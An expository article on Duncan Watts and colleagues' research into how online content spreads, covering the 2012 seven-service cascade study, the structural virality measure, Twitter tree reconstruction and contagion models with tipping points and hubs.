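# Duncan Watts's research on the structural virality of online diffusion

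## What "going viral" claims, and the 2012 test on seven online services

Structural virality measures how closely the online spread of a video, news story or product resembles an infection passing from person to person. It comes from research by Duncan Watts, a network sociologist known for a 2002 model of how a small disturbance can set off a large cascade in a network. He was at Yahoo! Research when he and his co-authors published their first study of the question in 2012, and at Microsoft Research when the second appeared in print in 2016.

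Someone who says that a video has "gone viral" claims that it became popular, usually fast, and that it did so by spreading from person to person. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), the second of the two studies, starts from these two claims. The comparison with disease is much older than the internet. *This is Viral* (Goel, 2013) quotes the nineteenth-century French writer Gustave Le Bon, who held that "the opinions and beliefs of crowds are specially propagated by contagion". By the late 1960s, researchers had turned the comparison into equations, some taken from epidemiology, in which people become more likely to adopt a product as more of the population already has it.

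Such models predict that the total number of adopters will follow an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off as the supply of new adopters runs out. Many real products follow this curve, and researchers commonly read it as a sign of contagion, but Goel and colleagues point out that advertising and mass media can produce it too. A large audience isn't proof of contagion either, since the Super Bowl reaches more than 100 million viewers from a single source. To tell the two mechanisms apart, researchers need to know who got the item from whom, and they could hardly collect that information on a large scale before people began sharing things online.

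The choice of cases also caused problems, because people study and retell the successes, while the failures leave little trace. Watts, Peretti and Frumin (2016), in *Viral Marketing for the Real World*, describe a contest in which a roomful of experts could not predict which of 60 websites would draw the most page views. They also examine a popular success story, Burger King's "subservient chicken" website, which reached millions of people. Journalists usually presented it as purely viral and left out the television advertisements, which had a budget of several million dollars.

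An *adoption* is a deliberate act of taking something up or reposting it, such as tweeting a link; merely seeing the link does not count. Suppose Ana finds a video on her own and tweets a link to it. Ben, Carla and Dev repost it from her, and Ella reposts it from Dev. These five adoptions make up one *cascade*, which can be drawn as a tree with Ana, the *seed*, at the root. Ana is the *parent* of Ben, Carla and Dev, and Dev is the parent of Ella, who is two steps from the seed. If Finn finds the same video on his own and tweets it, he starts a separate cascade.

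If 5,000 people had reposted the link directly from Ana, that would have been a *broadcast*. In *person-to-person spread*, the video could reach the same 5,000 people over many generations, with each adopter passing it to only a few others. It could also reach 5,000 adopters through thousands of people like Finn. The number of adopters would be the same in all three cases.

### The seven services

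In 2012 Goel, Watts and Goldstein published *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, a study of how much adoption comes from spread over several steps. Earlier studies had each examined a single platform, using their own measures. The three researchers chose seven services that differed in cost, timescale and how the data were obtained, reasoning that such different datasets were unlikely to share the same biases.

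| Service | What counted as an adoption | Size | Cascades that were a lone seed | Mean cascade size | Adoptions within one step of a seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! Kindness | Posting a kind act on a charity website | about 59,000 adopters | 89% | 1.2 | 99% |
| Zync | Starting a shared video session in Yahoo! Messenger | 374,000 adopters | 73% | 1.4 | 96% |
| The Secretary Game | Playing an online decision game | nearly 2,900 adopters | 94% | 1.2 | 97% |
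| Twitter news | Tweeting a link to a story from one of five news sites | 288,000 adoptions of 80,000 stories | 95% | 1.2 | 98% |
| Twitter videos | Tweeting a link to a YouTube video | 1.3 million adoptions of 540,000 videos | 96% | 1.1 | 96% |
| Friend Sense | Using a Facebook application about friends' political views | about 2,500 adopters | 84% | 1.4 | 94% |
| Yahoo! Voice | Buying credit for internet phone calls | 1.8 million adopters | 92% | 1.2 | 94% |

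For Kindness, Zync and the Secretary Game, the authors could directly observe the links between adopters. Kindness and the Secretary Game gave every user a personal web address to share, so the authors could tell who had referred anyone who arrived through it, whether it was shared by email, blog or instant message. In Zync, one user invited another by name.

For the other four services, the researchers knew who was connected to whom and when each person adopted, but had to infer who adopted from whom. If any of an adopter's contacts had adopted earlier, they treated the first to do so as the adopter's parent. Otherwise, they counted the adopter as a seed. This rule can add false links, because two friends with similar tastes may tweet the same story independently. The inferred trees therefore give an upper limit on the spread through each network. The method misses spoken recommendations,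 which the researchers suspected were few because people can share things so easily electronically, but they could not measure them. The three services with observed links gave much the same results, which lends some support to the inferred trees.

On Twitter, the researchers also risked catching a cascade halfway through, so they counted only links that had not appeared in the two weeks before they first saw them. They followed each cascade for at least two weeks. Most Twitter cascades ended within a day or two.

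To count the shapes of millions of trees, the researchers gave each shape a standard name, built up from the outermost branches. A lone seed is "x", a seed with one follower is "(x)", a seed with two followers is "(x,x)", and a chain of three people is "((x))". Branch names go in alphabetical order, so that two drawings of the same tree with the branches swapped get the same name. The researchers then calculated each shape's share of all cascades and the share of all adoptions that occurred in cascades of that shape.

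### Where the adoptions were

Between 73% and 96% of cascades, depending on the service, consisted of a seed alone. The next most common cascade in every service was a seed with one follower. Seven simple shapes covered more than 97% of the cascades in every service, and fewer than 4% of cascades went further than one step from the seed.

Viral spread could account for most adoptions even if nearly all cascades are tiny. Goel and colleagues illustrate this with influenza. Bird flu has probably jumped to humans hundreds or thousands of times, and nearly all of those jumps infected one person or a handful. Yet most of the people who ever caught it probably did so in the 1918 pandemic, which infected more than 500 million. Online cascades could have followed the same pattern. If 999 seeds spread to no one and one epidemic reached 100,000 adopters, 99.9% of the cascades would go nowhere, but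 99% of the adopters would belong to the epidemic.

The share of adoptions is therefore the figure that matters, and by that measure the spread did not resemble influenza. Between 94% and 99% of adoptions were either seeds or one step away from a seed. The seven simple shapes accounted for around 90% of adoptions, and in every service less than 10% of adoptions were in cascades of more than ten people. Large cascades were rare, and not large enough to make up a big share of adoptions. The mean cascade size was 1.2, so about five adopters in six were seeds, people who had not got the item from any other adopter the researchers could identify. The two kinds of share are easy to confuse. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is Viral Marketing a Myth?* reported that the best of the seven services got passed along more than once in 6% of cases, but the 6% was a share of adoptions.

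Pooling all the cascades might have hidden a few viral items, so the researchers also looked at items one by one. About 16,000 of the Twitter stories and videos were each posted independently by at least ten users. Fewer than 1% of these got most of their adoptions more than one step from a seed. *This Post Won't Go Viral* (Goel, 2011) summarises an earlier version of the study for general readers. That version used six services and a different Twitter sample, 36 million tweets with shortened links from September 2009. It also found that only 1% to 6% of adoptions occurred beyond the first step. *Online Social Network Analysis* (2015), a survey of the field, lists several other research groups that found mostly shallow, star-shaped cascades.

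The four largest cascades in the data all came from Twitter, and all died out after a few steps. In two of them, almost every adoption came directly from one user with a very large following. The largest and the fourth largest were separate introductions of the same new Justin Bieber music video, which had been heavily marketed and covered in the press. In the 1918 flu epidemic, by contrast, a sick person typically infected only a handful of others, and the epidemic grew large by passing through many generations of infection. Watts and his coauthors suggested that the sudden success of products such as Gmail or Facebook, often attributed to viral spread, might also owe more to advertising and news coverage, but they had no data on those products.

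Watts and his coauthors did know of things that spread over many generations. One internet chain letter had passed through hundreds of generations over more than ten years. Email viruses such as Melissa reached millions of computers, but they copied themselves without anyone's consent, whereas every adoption in the seven services was a decision. Some surveys pay participants to recruit the next wave, and these chains routinely run for many generations. The researchers also allowed that viral hits might exist that their data were too small to contain. This was a reasonable concern, since two of the seven services had fewer than 3,000 users each and none of the Yahoo! products was a famous success. The far larger Twitter sample in the 2016 paper did contain some long chains.

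### The case for many seeds

The 2012 paper ends by advising marketers not to plan on setting off an epidemic, but to try to get a little more out of each seed, for instance by making sharing easier. The reasoning goes back to Watts and Peretti's *Viral Marketing for the Real World* (2007), a short magazine version of the piece with Frumin. It depends on the *reproduction number*, *r*, the average number of further adoptions that one adoption directly causes. If *r* is above 1, each generation is larger than the last and growth is exponential, but if it is below 1, the generations shrink until the cascade dies out. A disease usually starts with a single patient, so it needs an *r* above 1 to reach many people. A company can buy its first 10,000 or 900,000 adoptions with advertising, so it can reach many people even if *r* is below 1.

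If *N* seeds adopt independently, the first step brings *N* × *r* more adopters, the second *N* × *r*², and so on. As long as *r* stays constant and below 1, the total comes to

*N* + *Nr* + *Nr*² + … = *N* / (1 − *r*).

The mean cascade size of 1.2, which four of the seven services shared, corresponds to an *r* of 1/6. At that rate, 10,000 seeds lead to about 1,667 adopters at the first step, 278 at the second and 46 at the third, and the total settles at 12,000, a 20% gain. If easier sharing doubles *r* to 1/3, the total rises to 15,000, so the number of adopters beyond the original seeds grows from 2,000 to 5,000 even though *r* is still far below 1. The formula also fits the other main result of 2012 fairly well, since an *r* of 1/6 puts about 97% of adopters within one step of a seed. "20 percent is nothing to scoff at," Goel told MIT Sloan Management Review, adding that other research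 had found gains of 30% or even 40% from measures such as a "share" link.

Watts and Peretti illustrated the idea with real campaigns, run with software that tracked who forwarded a message to whom. A petition for gun control went out to 22,582 people and reached 54,172. A Procter & Gamble detergent campaign had an *r* of only 0.041 but still gained about 40,000 people because it started with more than 960,000 seeds. The highest *r*, 0.769, came from an appeal in which a television network gave a dollar to hurricane relief for each participant. That campaign grew from 7,064 seeds to 30,608 participants, and a few of its chains reached 16 steps. None of the campaigns kept *r* above 1.

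Watts and colleagues acknowledge that a constant *r* is a simplification, and their own counts for the detergent campaign show how rough it can be. Each hundred seeds brought in fewer than four new people, while each hundred of those newcomers brought in 14 more. People who had heard from a friend were apparently more willing to pass the message on than people on a company mailing list.

The gains also varied more than the word "reliably", which Watts and Peretti use to describe the method, might suggest. In a test on The Huffington Post, a news site Peretti had helped to found, an advertising agency paid for about 30,000 views of seven advertisements and got about 189,000 more from sharing and free publicity. One advertisement accounted for 140,000 of the extra views, but each of the other six at least doubled its paid audience, and nobody had to predict which one would spread most.

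In *Seeding Viral Content*, Liu-Thompkins found that a campaign needs fewer seeds as the quality of its message rises, as one would expect from the formula if better messages have a higher *r*. She also advised against choosing seeds because they have many social connections. That advice is somewhat at odds with the largest cascades of 2012, two of which depended almost entirely on one user with an enormous following.

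## How structural virality is measured

Nearly all the cascades in the 2012 study were tiny, so it could describe them by listing a few common shapes. This does not work for large cascades, because two trees with several hundred adopters hardly ever have exactly the same shape. For the 2016 paper, Goel and colleagues therefore wanted a single number to place any cascade on a scale from broadcast to person-to-person spread.

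Watts and his coauthors set three requirements for a measure of structural virality. First, among cascades with the same number of adopters, a pure broadcast should get the lowest score, and a tree that branches over many generations should get a much higher one. Second, if every adopter passes the item to the same number of others, the score should rise with the number of generations. Third, a large broadcast should score no higher than a small one, because reaching ten million people from one source is no more like the spread of an infection than reaching ten thousand. The scale also has no cut-off above which a cascade counts as "viral".

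### Average distance instead of depth

Many earlier studies report a cascade's *depth*, the number of steps from the seed to the most distant adopter. Depth is an obvious way to measure structural virality, but a single long branch can determine it. Suppose a celebrity posts a video, 989 people repost it directly from her, and one more repost starts a chain of ten people. The depth is 10, even though nearly everyone got the video from the celebrity.

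Using the average depth of all adopters solves this problem, since the average here is only 1.04, but it fails in another case. Suppose an unknown user posts the video, it passes from person to person for ten steps until it reaches the celebrity, and 989 people then repost it from her. Most adopters are 11 steps from the seed, so the average depth is about 11, even though one person is responsible for nearly all the adoptions.

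Structural virality avoids both problems by measuring how far adopters are from each other. It is the average number of steps between all pairs of adopters, counted along the tree. In the small cascade that Ana started, Ben and Ella are three steps apart, because the path between them runs through Ana and Dev. The five adopters form ten pairs, whose distances add up to 18, so the structural virality is 1.8. For a tree *T* with *n* adopters, where *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between adopters *i* and *j*, the formula is

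*ν*(*T*) = [1 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ.

The double sum counts each pair twice, once in each order, so the divisor is *n*(*n* − 1) rather than *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

The idea behind structural virality comes from chemistry. In 1947 Harry Wiener added up the distances between all pairs of carbon atoms in paraffin molecules and used the total, which chemists call the Wiener index, to help predict their boiling points. Structural virality uses the average instead of the total, so that a cascade does not score higher merely because it contains more pairs.

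For some simple trees, the three measures come out as follows:

| Shape of the cascade | Adopters | Depth | Average depth | Structural virality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | 7 | 1 | 0.86 | 1.71 |
| Tree in which each adopter passes the item to two others | 7 | 2 | 1.43 | 2.29 |
| Single chain | 7 | 6 | 3.00 | 2.67 |
| The same two-way branching, continued for five generations | 63 | 5 | 4.10 | 6.59 |
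| Broadcast with one ten-step branch | 1,000 | 10 | 1.04 | 2.09 |
| Ten-step path that ends in a broadcast | 1,000 | 11 | 10.93 | 2.09 |
| Two broadcasts, one directly after the other | 100 | 2 | 1.48 | 2.47 |
| Two broadcasts with a ten-step path between them | 109 | 11 | 5.90 | 6.83 |

In the seven-person broadcast, the seed is one step from each of the six others, and those six are two steps from each other. The distances add up to 36 over 21 pairs, for an average of 1.71. A broadcast involving *n* people scores 2 − 2/*n*, so its score is always below 2. The branching tree scores higher with each generation, as Watts and his coauthors wanted. The two celebrity cascades both score 2.09, close to the score of a pure broadcast.

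Strictly speaking, structural virality for a given number of adopters is greatest for a chain with no branches, although Goel and colleagues write that it is greatest for large trees that grew through many small branchings. A chain of 100 people scores about 34, whereas a two-way branching tree with 127 people scores only 8.4. An extremely high score therefore indicates a tree that looks more like a long chain than a branching epidemic.

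A cascade with a low score can also contain more than one broadcast. Suppose a popular user posts a link and 50 people repost it from her. One of them is also popular, and 49 more people repost the link from him. This cascade scores 2.47, not far above the 1.98 of a single broadcast to 99 people. If the two audiences were equal in size, the score would not go above 2.5, however large they were. If ten popular users reposted from the same seed, and each had an equally large audience, the score would approach 3.8. A score between 2 and 4 is therefore compatible with one broadcast, a handful of broadcasts or a small branching tree.

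Goel and colleagues themselves point out that the measure gives a misleadingly high score to two large broadcasts connected by a long path. Putting ten steps between the two popular users in the example above raises the score from 2.47 to 6.83. That is higher than the score of the 63-person branching tree, although 98 of the 109 adopters still got the link directly from one of two people. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that few people would call such a cascade viral, but argue that the problem matters only if these trees are common in real data.

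The formula uses only the finished tree and makes no assumption about how appealing the item was, what network it travelled through or how quickly it spread. It therefore works on any cascade whose links are known, but this also limits what can be inferred about causes from a score. A high score means that adoptions are connected through long paths, which several different processes could have produced.

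### Calculating the score quickly

A cascade with 10,000 adopters contains about 50 million pairs, so measuring every distance would be slow. Mathematicians had already found a much faster way to compute the Wiener index. It uses the size of each adopter's *subtree*, which is the adopter plus everyone who got the item from them, directly or through others.

Consider the link between an adopter and their parent. If the adopter's subtree contains *s* people, then *n* − *s* people are on the other side of the link. Every path from one side to the other must cross it, so the link adds one step to the distance between *s*(*n* − *s*) pairs. Adding up this figure for every link gives the total of all the distances. If *S* is the sum of all the subtree sizes and *Q* is the sum of their squares, the average comes to

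*ν*(*T*) = 2(*nS* − *Q*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

In the seven-person branching tree, the seed's subtree contains all seven people, each of its two followers has a subtree of three, and each of the four people at the ends has a subtree of one. These seven sizes add up to 17, and their squares add up to 71. The total distance is 7 × 17 − 71 = 48, and dividing by the 21 pairs gives 2.29, the same as counting the pairs one by one. A computer can start with the outermost adopters and work back to the seed, visiting each person once, so the computing time grows in proportion to the number of adopters rather than its square.

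### Other measures, and the position of the seed

Goel and colleagues also tried three other measures on all their cascades with at least 100 adopters. They compared the results by rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the cascades in the same order and −1 if the orders are exactly opposite.

| Alternative measure | Rank correlation with structural virality |
|---|---|
| Largest number of people who adopted directly from one person, as a share of the cascade | −0.79 |
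| Probability that two randomly chosen adopters have different parents | 0.73 |
| Average depth | 0.90 |

The first correlation is negative because a cascade with one dominant broadcast is less viral. The main results were similar whichever measure was used. The close agreement with average depth suggests that long paths leading to a late broadcast were too rare to change the overall ranking much. The agreement was looser for the other two measures, which directly capture how concentrated the adoptions were. For example, in the cascade with two successive broadcasts, the largest broadcast accounts for half the adopters, a division that the score of 2.47 does not show.

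Structural virality does not depend on which adopter was the seed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Go viral or go broadcast?*, consider this a serious flaw, because a cascade has a direction and different cascades can have the same score. For example, a seed with two followers and a chain of three people both score 1.33. Six adopters can form 20 different trees when the seed is marked, but these trees have only six distinct values of structural virality.

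Zhang and colleagues proposed an alternative to structural virality. For each adopter who passed the item on, they calculate the average distance to everyone further down the same branch, then add up these averages. A pure broadcast scores 1, and a chain of *n* people that starts at one end scores (*n* − 1)(*n* + 2)/4. They tested the measure on Reddit discussion threads, treating each post as a seed and each comment as an adopter. Among threads with ten members, their measure produced 412 different values, compared with 53 for structural virality.

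A measure that distinguishes more trees does not necessarily rank them better. The two 1,000-person celebrity cascades are the same tree with the seed in different places, so both have a structural virality of 2.09. On the alternative measure, the cascade that the celebrity started scores about 28, and the one that reached her after ten steps scores about 66. The second score is far above the 1 of a pure broadcast, although she accounts for nearly all the adoptions in both cascades. Goel and colleagues rejected average depth because it gave this kind of result. The alternative is also a sum, so it tends to increase with the size of the tree, which would make it harder to study popularity and shape separately. It would be more useful to someone who wanted to know whether an item started with a famous account or reached one later.

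### How the researchers identified each parent

All these measures require a tree, which Twitter's data did not include. When someone used the site's retweet button, Twitter recorded the original tweet but not necessarily the person from whom the user got it. Many people also copied a link into a new tweet, sometimes without naming their source. Goel and colleagues therefore reconstructed the trees from the time of each post and the accounts each user followed.

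They began by listing everyone who could have shown the item to the adopter. At the time, a user's timeline contained tweets from the accounts they followed and tweets that those accounts had officially retweeted. Anyone who had put the item into the adopter's timeline before the adopter posted it was a possible parent. The choice among them depended on how the adopter had posted it:

- **Official retweets** made up 65% of cases. The researchers used the identity of the original tweet to find who had brought it into the user's timeline, and made that person the parent. If Dev retweets Ana, and Ella sees Ana's tweet only because she follows Dev, Ella's parent is Dev.
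- **Credited reposts** made up 10%. In these, the user copied the item and named a source, usually by writing "RT" and a username. The parent was whoever had most recently brought the named person's post into the timeline. This might be the named person or someone the adopter followed who had also credited them.
- **Uncredited reposts** made up the other 25%. With no source to go on, the researchers chose the followed account that had most recently brought the item into the timeline.

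As in the 2012 study, adopters without a suitable parent counted as new seeds. These included users who had officially retweeted a tweet that never appeared in their timelines, perhaps after finding it while browsing.

To check the rule for uncredited reposts, the researchers applied it to official retweets, whose parents they knew almost for certain. It picked the correct parent 79% of the time. If the parents of official retweets and credited reposts are all correct, the overall accuracy is 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 79%, or about 95%.

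In a cascade of 100 people, that would mean about five wrong links out of 99. The estimate assumes that uncredited reposts work like official retweets, which may be too generous. Someone who posts a URL without credit may have found it on a news site, in which case none of the possible parents is correct. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that, as in the 2012 study, friends with similar tastes could produce false links.

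Spread outside Twitter causes the opposite error. If Ben emails a link to a friend who then tweets it, the researchers see two cascades instead of one. To check whether this distorted their results, they repeated the analysis on hashtags of at least five words, such as #ThisIsALongHashtag, which people were unlikely to have picked up outside Twitter. The 58,000 hashtag cascades with at least 100 adopters had a similar pattern of sizes and scores to the link cascades. This is good evidence that email and other sites did not produce the main findings. It is weaker evidence about people who discovered an item through Twitter's own search pages, because they would still appear as new seeds.

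### How much the tree depends on the rule

A team that included researchers at Indiana University later examined how far such reconstructions can be trusted. They used Twitter cascades of true and false rumours from 2006 to 2017. Earlier researchers had rebuilt these cascades from retweet times, assuming that people reshare only from accounts they follow. The team considered that assumption less and less realistic, because algorithms now put posts from many other accounts into people's feeds.

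Their own method treats everyone who shared the item earlier as a possible parent and assigns each a probability, which is higher for people with more followers and those who shared the item more recently. The researchers tried three ways of balancing these two factors and three degrees of preference for recent posts, giving nine settings. For each setting, they drew 100 possible versions of every cascade. They compared individual links in the 28,062 cascades with at least three people, since a cascade of two can have only one shape.

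The versions differed greatly. The researchers measured the overlap between two versions as the number of links they shared, divided by the number of distinct links in either. In cascades of more than about 100 people, the average overlap was below 0.2. For two versions of a 100-person cascade, an overlap of 0.2 means that they share only 33 of their 99 links.

The overall statistics changed as well. The team compared ten sets of trees, nine from the different settings and one from the older method, in pairs on depth, breadth (the largest number of adopters at any one distance from the seed) and structural virality. Of the 135 comparisons, 122 showed a statistically significant difference. But with so many cascades, even a small difference can be significant, so the size of the gaps is more informative. The share of cascades above a given structural virality never differed by more than about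 10 percentage points between any two of the nine settings. The largest gap between those settings and the older method was 16 to 20 points for structural virality and 31 to 37 points for depth, so structural virality was the more stable of the two.

These figures do not apply directly to the 2016 study. The Indiana team chose parents at random from everyone who had shared an item earlier, and did not claim that its trees were more accurate than others. Goel and colleagues considered only people who had put the item into the adopter's timeline, and in three-quarters of cases they had a retweet record or a named source to guide them. Their trees should therefore be considerably more reliable, although nobody has rebuilt the 2016 cascades under other rules to measure the difference.

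In the Indiana results, giving more weight to recent posts increased both depth and structural virality, because it attached people to the ends of existing chains instead of to an early, popular account. In 2016, Goel and colleagues always chose the most recent source for uncredited reposts, whereas the 2012 study had chosen the earliest. If the 2016 rule had any overall effect, it probably made cascades look more viral than they were. That error would not undermine a finding that most large cascades are close to broadcasts.

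Missing links would have had the opposite effect. If the researchers had missed the link between the two popular users in the earlier example, they would have recorded two broadcasts of 50 people, each scoring 1.96, instead of one cascade scoring 2.47. Both would also have fallen below the 100-adopter minimum and dropped out of the analysis. A few missing links would likewise break a long chain into short pieces. The hashtag results make it unlikely that this happened often enough to reverse the findings, but they cannot show how many long chains the study missed. Even complete records from a platform might not always show who led someone to share a video, since that person may have seen it from several people first.

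## What the Twitter study of 2016 found

Goel and colleagues collected every tweet from July 2011 to June 2012 that linked to one of about 30 popular websites. They sorted the sites into four groups: news outlets such as the BBC and The New York Times, video sites such as YouTube, image sites such as Instagram, and three "petitions" sites, including the fundraising site Kickstarter. The tweets linked to about 622 million different items, which users posted about 1.2 billion times. As in the 2012 study, the researchers left out links that were already circulating, this time by checking the previous month. They followed the cascades for a month after the collection period ended.

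The full dataset looked much like the 2012 data. The mean cascade size was 1.3, and about 99% of adoptions were seeds or one step away from a seed. The main findings concern the 219,855 cascades, about one in 4,000, that reached 100 adopters. Only about one in 100,000 reached 1,000.

Goel and colleagues estimated that "viral hits" occur only about once in a million cascades, so they needed around a billion cascades to study a few hundred hits. At that rate, the 2012 Twitter sample of roughly 1.4 million cascades would have contained one or two hits.

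### Cascades of every shape

To see what popular cascades looked like, the researchers ranked those with 100 to 1,000 adopters by structural virality, divided the ranking into six bands and picked one cascade at random from each. They did this only once to avoid choosing the most attractive set of examples. The six scores ranged from about 2, for a cascade that was almost a pure broadcast, to 34, and several cascades in between mixed broadcast with person-to-person spread.

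Goel and colleagues call the highest-scoring cascade an ideal example of a branching structure. But it must have contained some very long chains, since even a two-way branching tree of about 1,000 people scores only 14.

The researchers found a continuous range of cascade shapes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a *tipping point*, a critical level of contagiousness above which an item takes off and below which it dies out. If popular items had either crossed such a point or depended on a broadcast, most large cascades should have one of two distinct shapes. In his 2013 article, Goel wrote that the data contained hundreds of truly viral events, which he took as proof that viral spread is rare but real.

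One of the six cascades ended in less than an hour and another took about three days, but the faster ones were not consistently more viral in structure. The growth curves of the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring cascades were almost identical. Six cascades are too few to measure how speed and shape are related in general, but they support the older warning against inferring contagion from growth curves.

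The 2016 results changed the understanding of large cascades more than that of ordinary ones. The larger sample contained the long chains that had been missing from the 2012 study, which the researchers now described as giving a "qualitatively incomplete view of diffusion" because it had captured only relatively small events. The 2012 finding about where most adoptions occur still held.

### Popularity and shape

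Although every shape occurred, some were much more common than others.

| Content | Median structural virality | Correlation between size and structural virality |
|---|---|---|
| Images and videos | Under 3, even above 10,000 reposts | About 0 |
| Petitions | 7 to 8 at all sizes | 0.04 |
| News | About 3 at 100 adopters, rising to under 8 at 3,000 | 0.2 |

The typical cascade for images and videos was close to a broadcast, however popular it became. Petitions were considerably more viral. Goel and colleagues compare the petitions' scores to those of a tree that branches for three or four generations. This comparison is roughly right if each adopter passes the petition to many others, but if each passes it to only two, the tree must branch for five or six generations to reach the same score.

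News lies between the two. Its median structural virality more than doubled from the smallest cascades to the largest, but the correlation between size and structural virality was only 0.2 because news cascades of the same size differed so much in structure. Even for news, the number of people who shared a story is a poor guide to how it reached them.

Scores are also low on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. In the Weibo data in *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020), the median score for cascades of fewer than 3,000 people rose only from 1.967 to 2.258 with cascade size.

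Goel and colleagues infer from the low scores and weak correlations that if any one feature consistently explains popularity, it is the size of the largest broadcast. Image and video cascades with 10,000 adopters scored about the same as those with 100. More generations would have raised the score, so most of the extra adopters must have come from larger broadcasts.

The inference is strong for images and videos, although two broadcasts can also produce a score below 3. For petitions, a score of 7 or 8 means no single broadcast accounts for most of the adopters. The inference also fits large news cascades less well, because they typically involved more generations than small ones. Goel and colleagues don't make these distinctions in their abstract, where they write that popularity is "largely driven by the size of the largest broadcast". Images and videos far outnumber news stories and petitions,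 so they largely determine the results for the whole sample.

The researchers suspected that petitions were different because few accounts with very large audiences post them, so they have to spread in other ways. They thought the same was true, to a lesser extent, of news. Celebrities, some of whom had tens of millions of followers, were more likely to post personal and visual material. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. One way to do so would be to compare petitions and videos that started from accounts with similar followings.

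### A contagion model

Goel and colleagues then asked whether one simple process could together reproduce the many tiny cascades, the few large ones of very different shapes, and the weak connection between size and shape. They simulated a standard model of disease spread on a network of 25 million members. Each run began with one randomly chosen seed. Every new adopter had one chance to pass the item to each contact who had not yet adopted it, with a fixed probability of success, *β*. The run ended when nobody new adopted. If members have *k* contacts on average, the reproduction number is *r* = *kβ*.

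Because large cascades are so rare, the researchers ran about a billion simulations for each combination of settings, and more than 100 billion in total. They considered only values of *r* below 1, since a higher value would make large cascades far more common than they are. They tried four versions of the model:

1. **Random network, equally contagious items.** In this network, any two members are equally likely to be linked, so nearly everyone has a similar number of contacts. Cascade sizes stayed close to the average, whatever the settings. The model could not produce Twitter's mixture of countless tiny cascades and a few enormous ones.
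2. **Random network, items that differ in contagiousness.** Most items had a low *β* and a few had a high one. This produced a realistic range of sizes, but larger cascades were also much more viral. Nobody in a random network has a huge audience, so a cascade can become large only by continuing for many generations.
3. **Scale-free network, equally contagious items.** In a *scale-free network*, most members have few links and a few have enormous numbers. Here the number of followers ranged from 10 to a million. This version came closest to the Twitter data.
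4. **Scale-free network, items that differ in contagiousness.** The researchers hoped that this would produce a wider range of shapes, but it did not. More contagious items led to larger cascades, not to more viral cascades of the same size. The correlation between size and structural virality also became too high.

The failure of the second version suggests that differences in appeal alone cannot explain the results. Some members must have very large audiences.

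### Tipping points and hubs

In standard theory, members with very large numbers of links, or *hubs*, also lower the tipping point. A person with 1,000 links is 100 times as easy to reach as a person with 10, so the people whom a contagion reaches have more links than average. If *k* is the mean number of links and *σ* is the standard deviation, they have *k*(1 + (*σ*/*k*)²) links on average. The contagion grows if each of them passes it to more than one other person, which happens when *r* is above

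*c* = 1 / (1 + (*σ*/*k*)²).

In a random network with an average of 100 links, the standard deviation is about 10, so *c* is 0.99 and the tipping point is close to the usual value of 1. If *σ* is ten times *k*, *c* is 1/101, or about 0.01. In a scale-free network, the standard deviation grows with the size of the network, so the tipping point approaches zero. Goel and colleagues conclude that the distinction between items above and below a tipping point is largely irrelevant to the popular cascades they studied.

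This argument applies most directly when links work in both directions. On Twitter, an account may have a million followers but follow only a hundred people, so it can reach a large audience without being especially easy to reach itself. Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020), in *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, point out that the 2016 simulations did not account for any correlation between how many people a member follows and how many follow that member. Without such a correlation, an item is no more likely to reach a hub than any other member, and the tipping point returns to *r* = 1.

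The simulated results fit this second view better. If an *r* of 0.5 had been far above the tipping point, large outbreaks should have been common, but only about one run in a thousand reached 100 adopters. Hubs can still explain these rare successes. An item with an *r* of 0.5 usually dies out quickly, but occasionally it reaches someone with a huge following and gains hundreds or thousands of adopters at once, so it can become popular without exponential growth.

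### How well the model fitted

The third version came closest when *r* was about 0.5 and the exponent about 2.3. The exponent describes how quickly members become rarer as follower count rises, and 2.3 is consistent with measurements of Twitter itself. With these settings, about one cascade in a thousand reached 100 adopters. These cascades had a mean structural virality of 5, which the researchers considered in line with the data, and the correlation between structural virality and size fell within the observed range of 0 to 0.2.

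The model matches the first of these figures less closely than it seems to, because Goel and colleagues give two different rates for Twitter. They report one popular cascade in 4,000 in describing the data, but one in 1,000 in their introduction and in assessing the model. The count of 219,855 popular cascades out of almost a billion supports the lower rate, so the model produced popular cascades about four times too often. It probably also made the average cascade too large. By the formula in the first section, an *r* of 0.5 gives a mean size of 2, whereas the observed mean of 1.3 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.23.

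The model also failed to reproduce the variety of cascade shapes. On Twitter, cascades with the same number of adopters could be broadcasts, long chains or almost anything in between, but simulated cascades of the same size were much more alike. The researchers left this as a problem for future models. They cautioned that even a good match would not show that the model describes how people actually share things, although a bad match can rule a model out.

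*T-RECS* (2021), which introduces a software tool for simulating recommender systems, reports a smaller replication with networks of one million members and about 2.1 million runs. The replication found a similar rate of popular cascades, a correlation of 0.086 between size and structural virality, and a mean structural virality of about 3.7. *T-RECS* also gives 3.7 as the original result, but the text of the 2016 paper gives 5. If the runs were evenly divided among the 25 combinations of settings, the replication's mean comes from only about 80 popular cascades, too few to settle which figure is right.

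### Later models

Gleeson and colleagues looked more closely at how many people repost directly from each user. They studied 7,736 cascades about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage and 39,547 cascades of links from October 2010, using the 2016 study's method to identify whom each user had reposted from. After the first few generations, the average number of further reposts per repost stayed roughly constant. It was 0.46 for the referendum tweets and 0.90 for the links, although the link sample overrepresented large cascades.

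They then compared two explanations of why people repost. In the first, as in the 2016 model, every follower is equally likely to repost a message. In the second, people who follow many accounts are less likely to repost each message because they have less attention for each one. The limited-attention model better matched the observed numbers of direct reposts.

The team also derived a formula for average structural virality, so that researchers can estimate it without running billions of simulations. The formula predicted 1.44 for the referendum cascades and 1.81 for the links, close to the observed 1.47 and 1.77. These averages are low because most of the cascades were tiny, and a cascade of two people scores 1, so researchers can learn little from them about the diversity of large cascades.

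The same mathematics helps explain why large cascades can have low scores. Average structural virality increases without limit as *r* approaches 1, provided the number of direct reposts does not vary too widely. But when a few users receive enormous numbers of direct reposts, as on Twitter, the average can remain finite even when *r* reaches 1.

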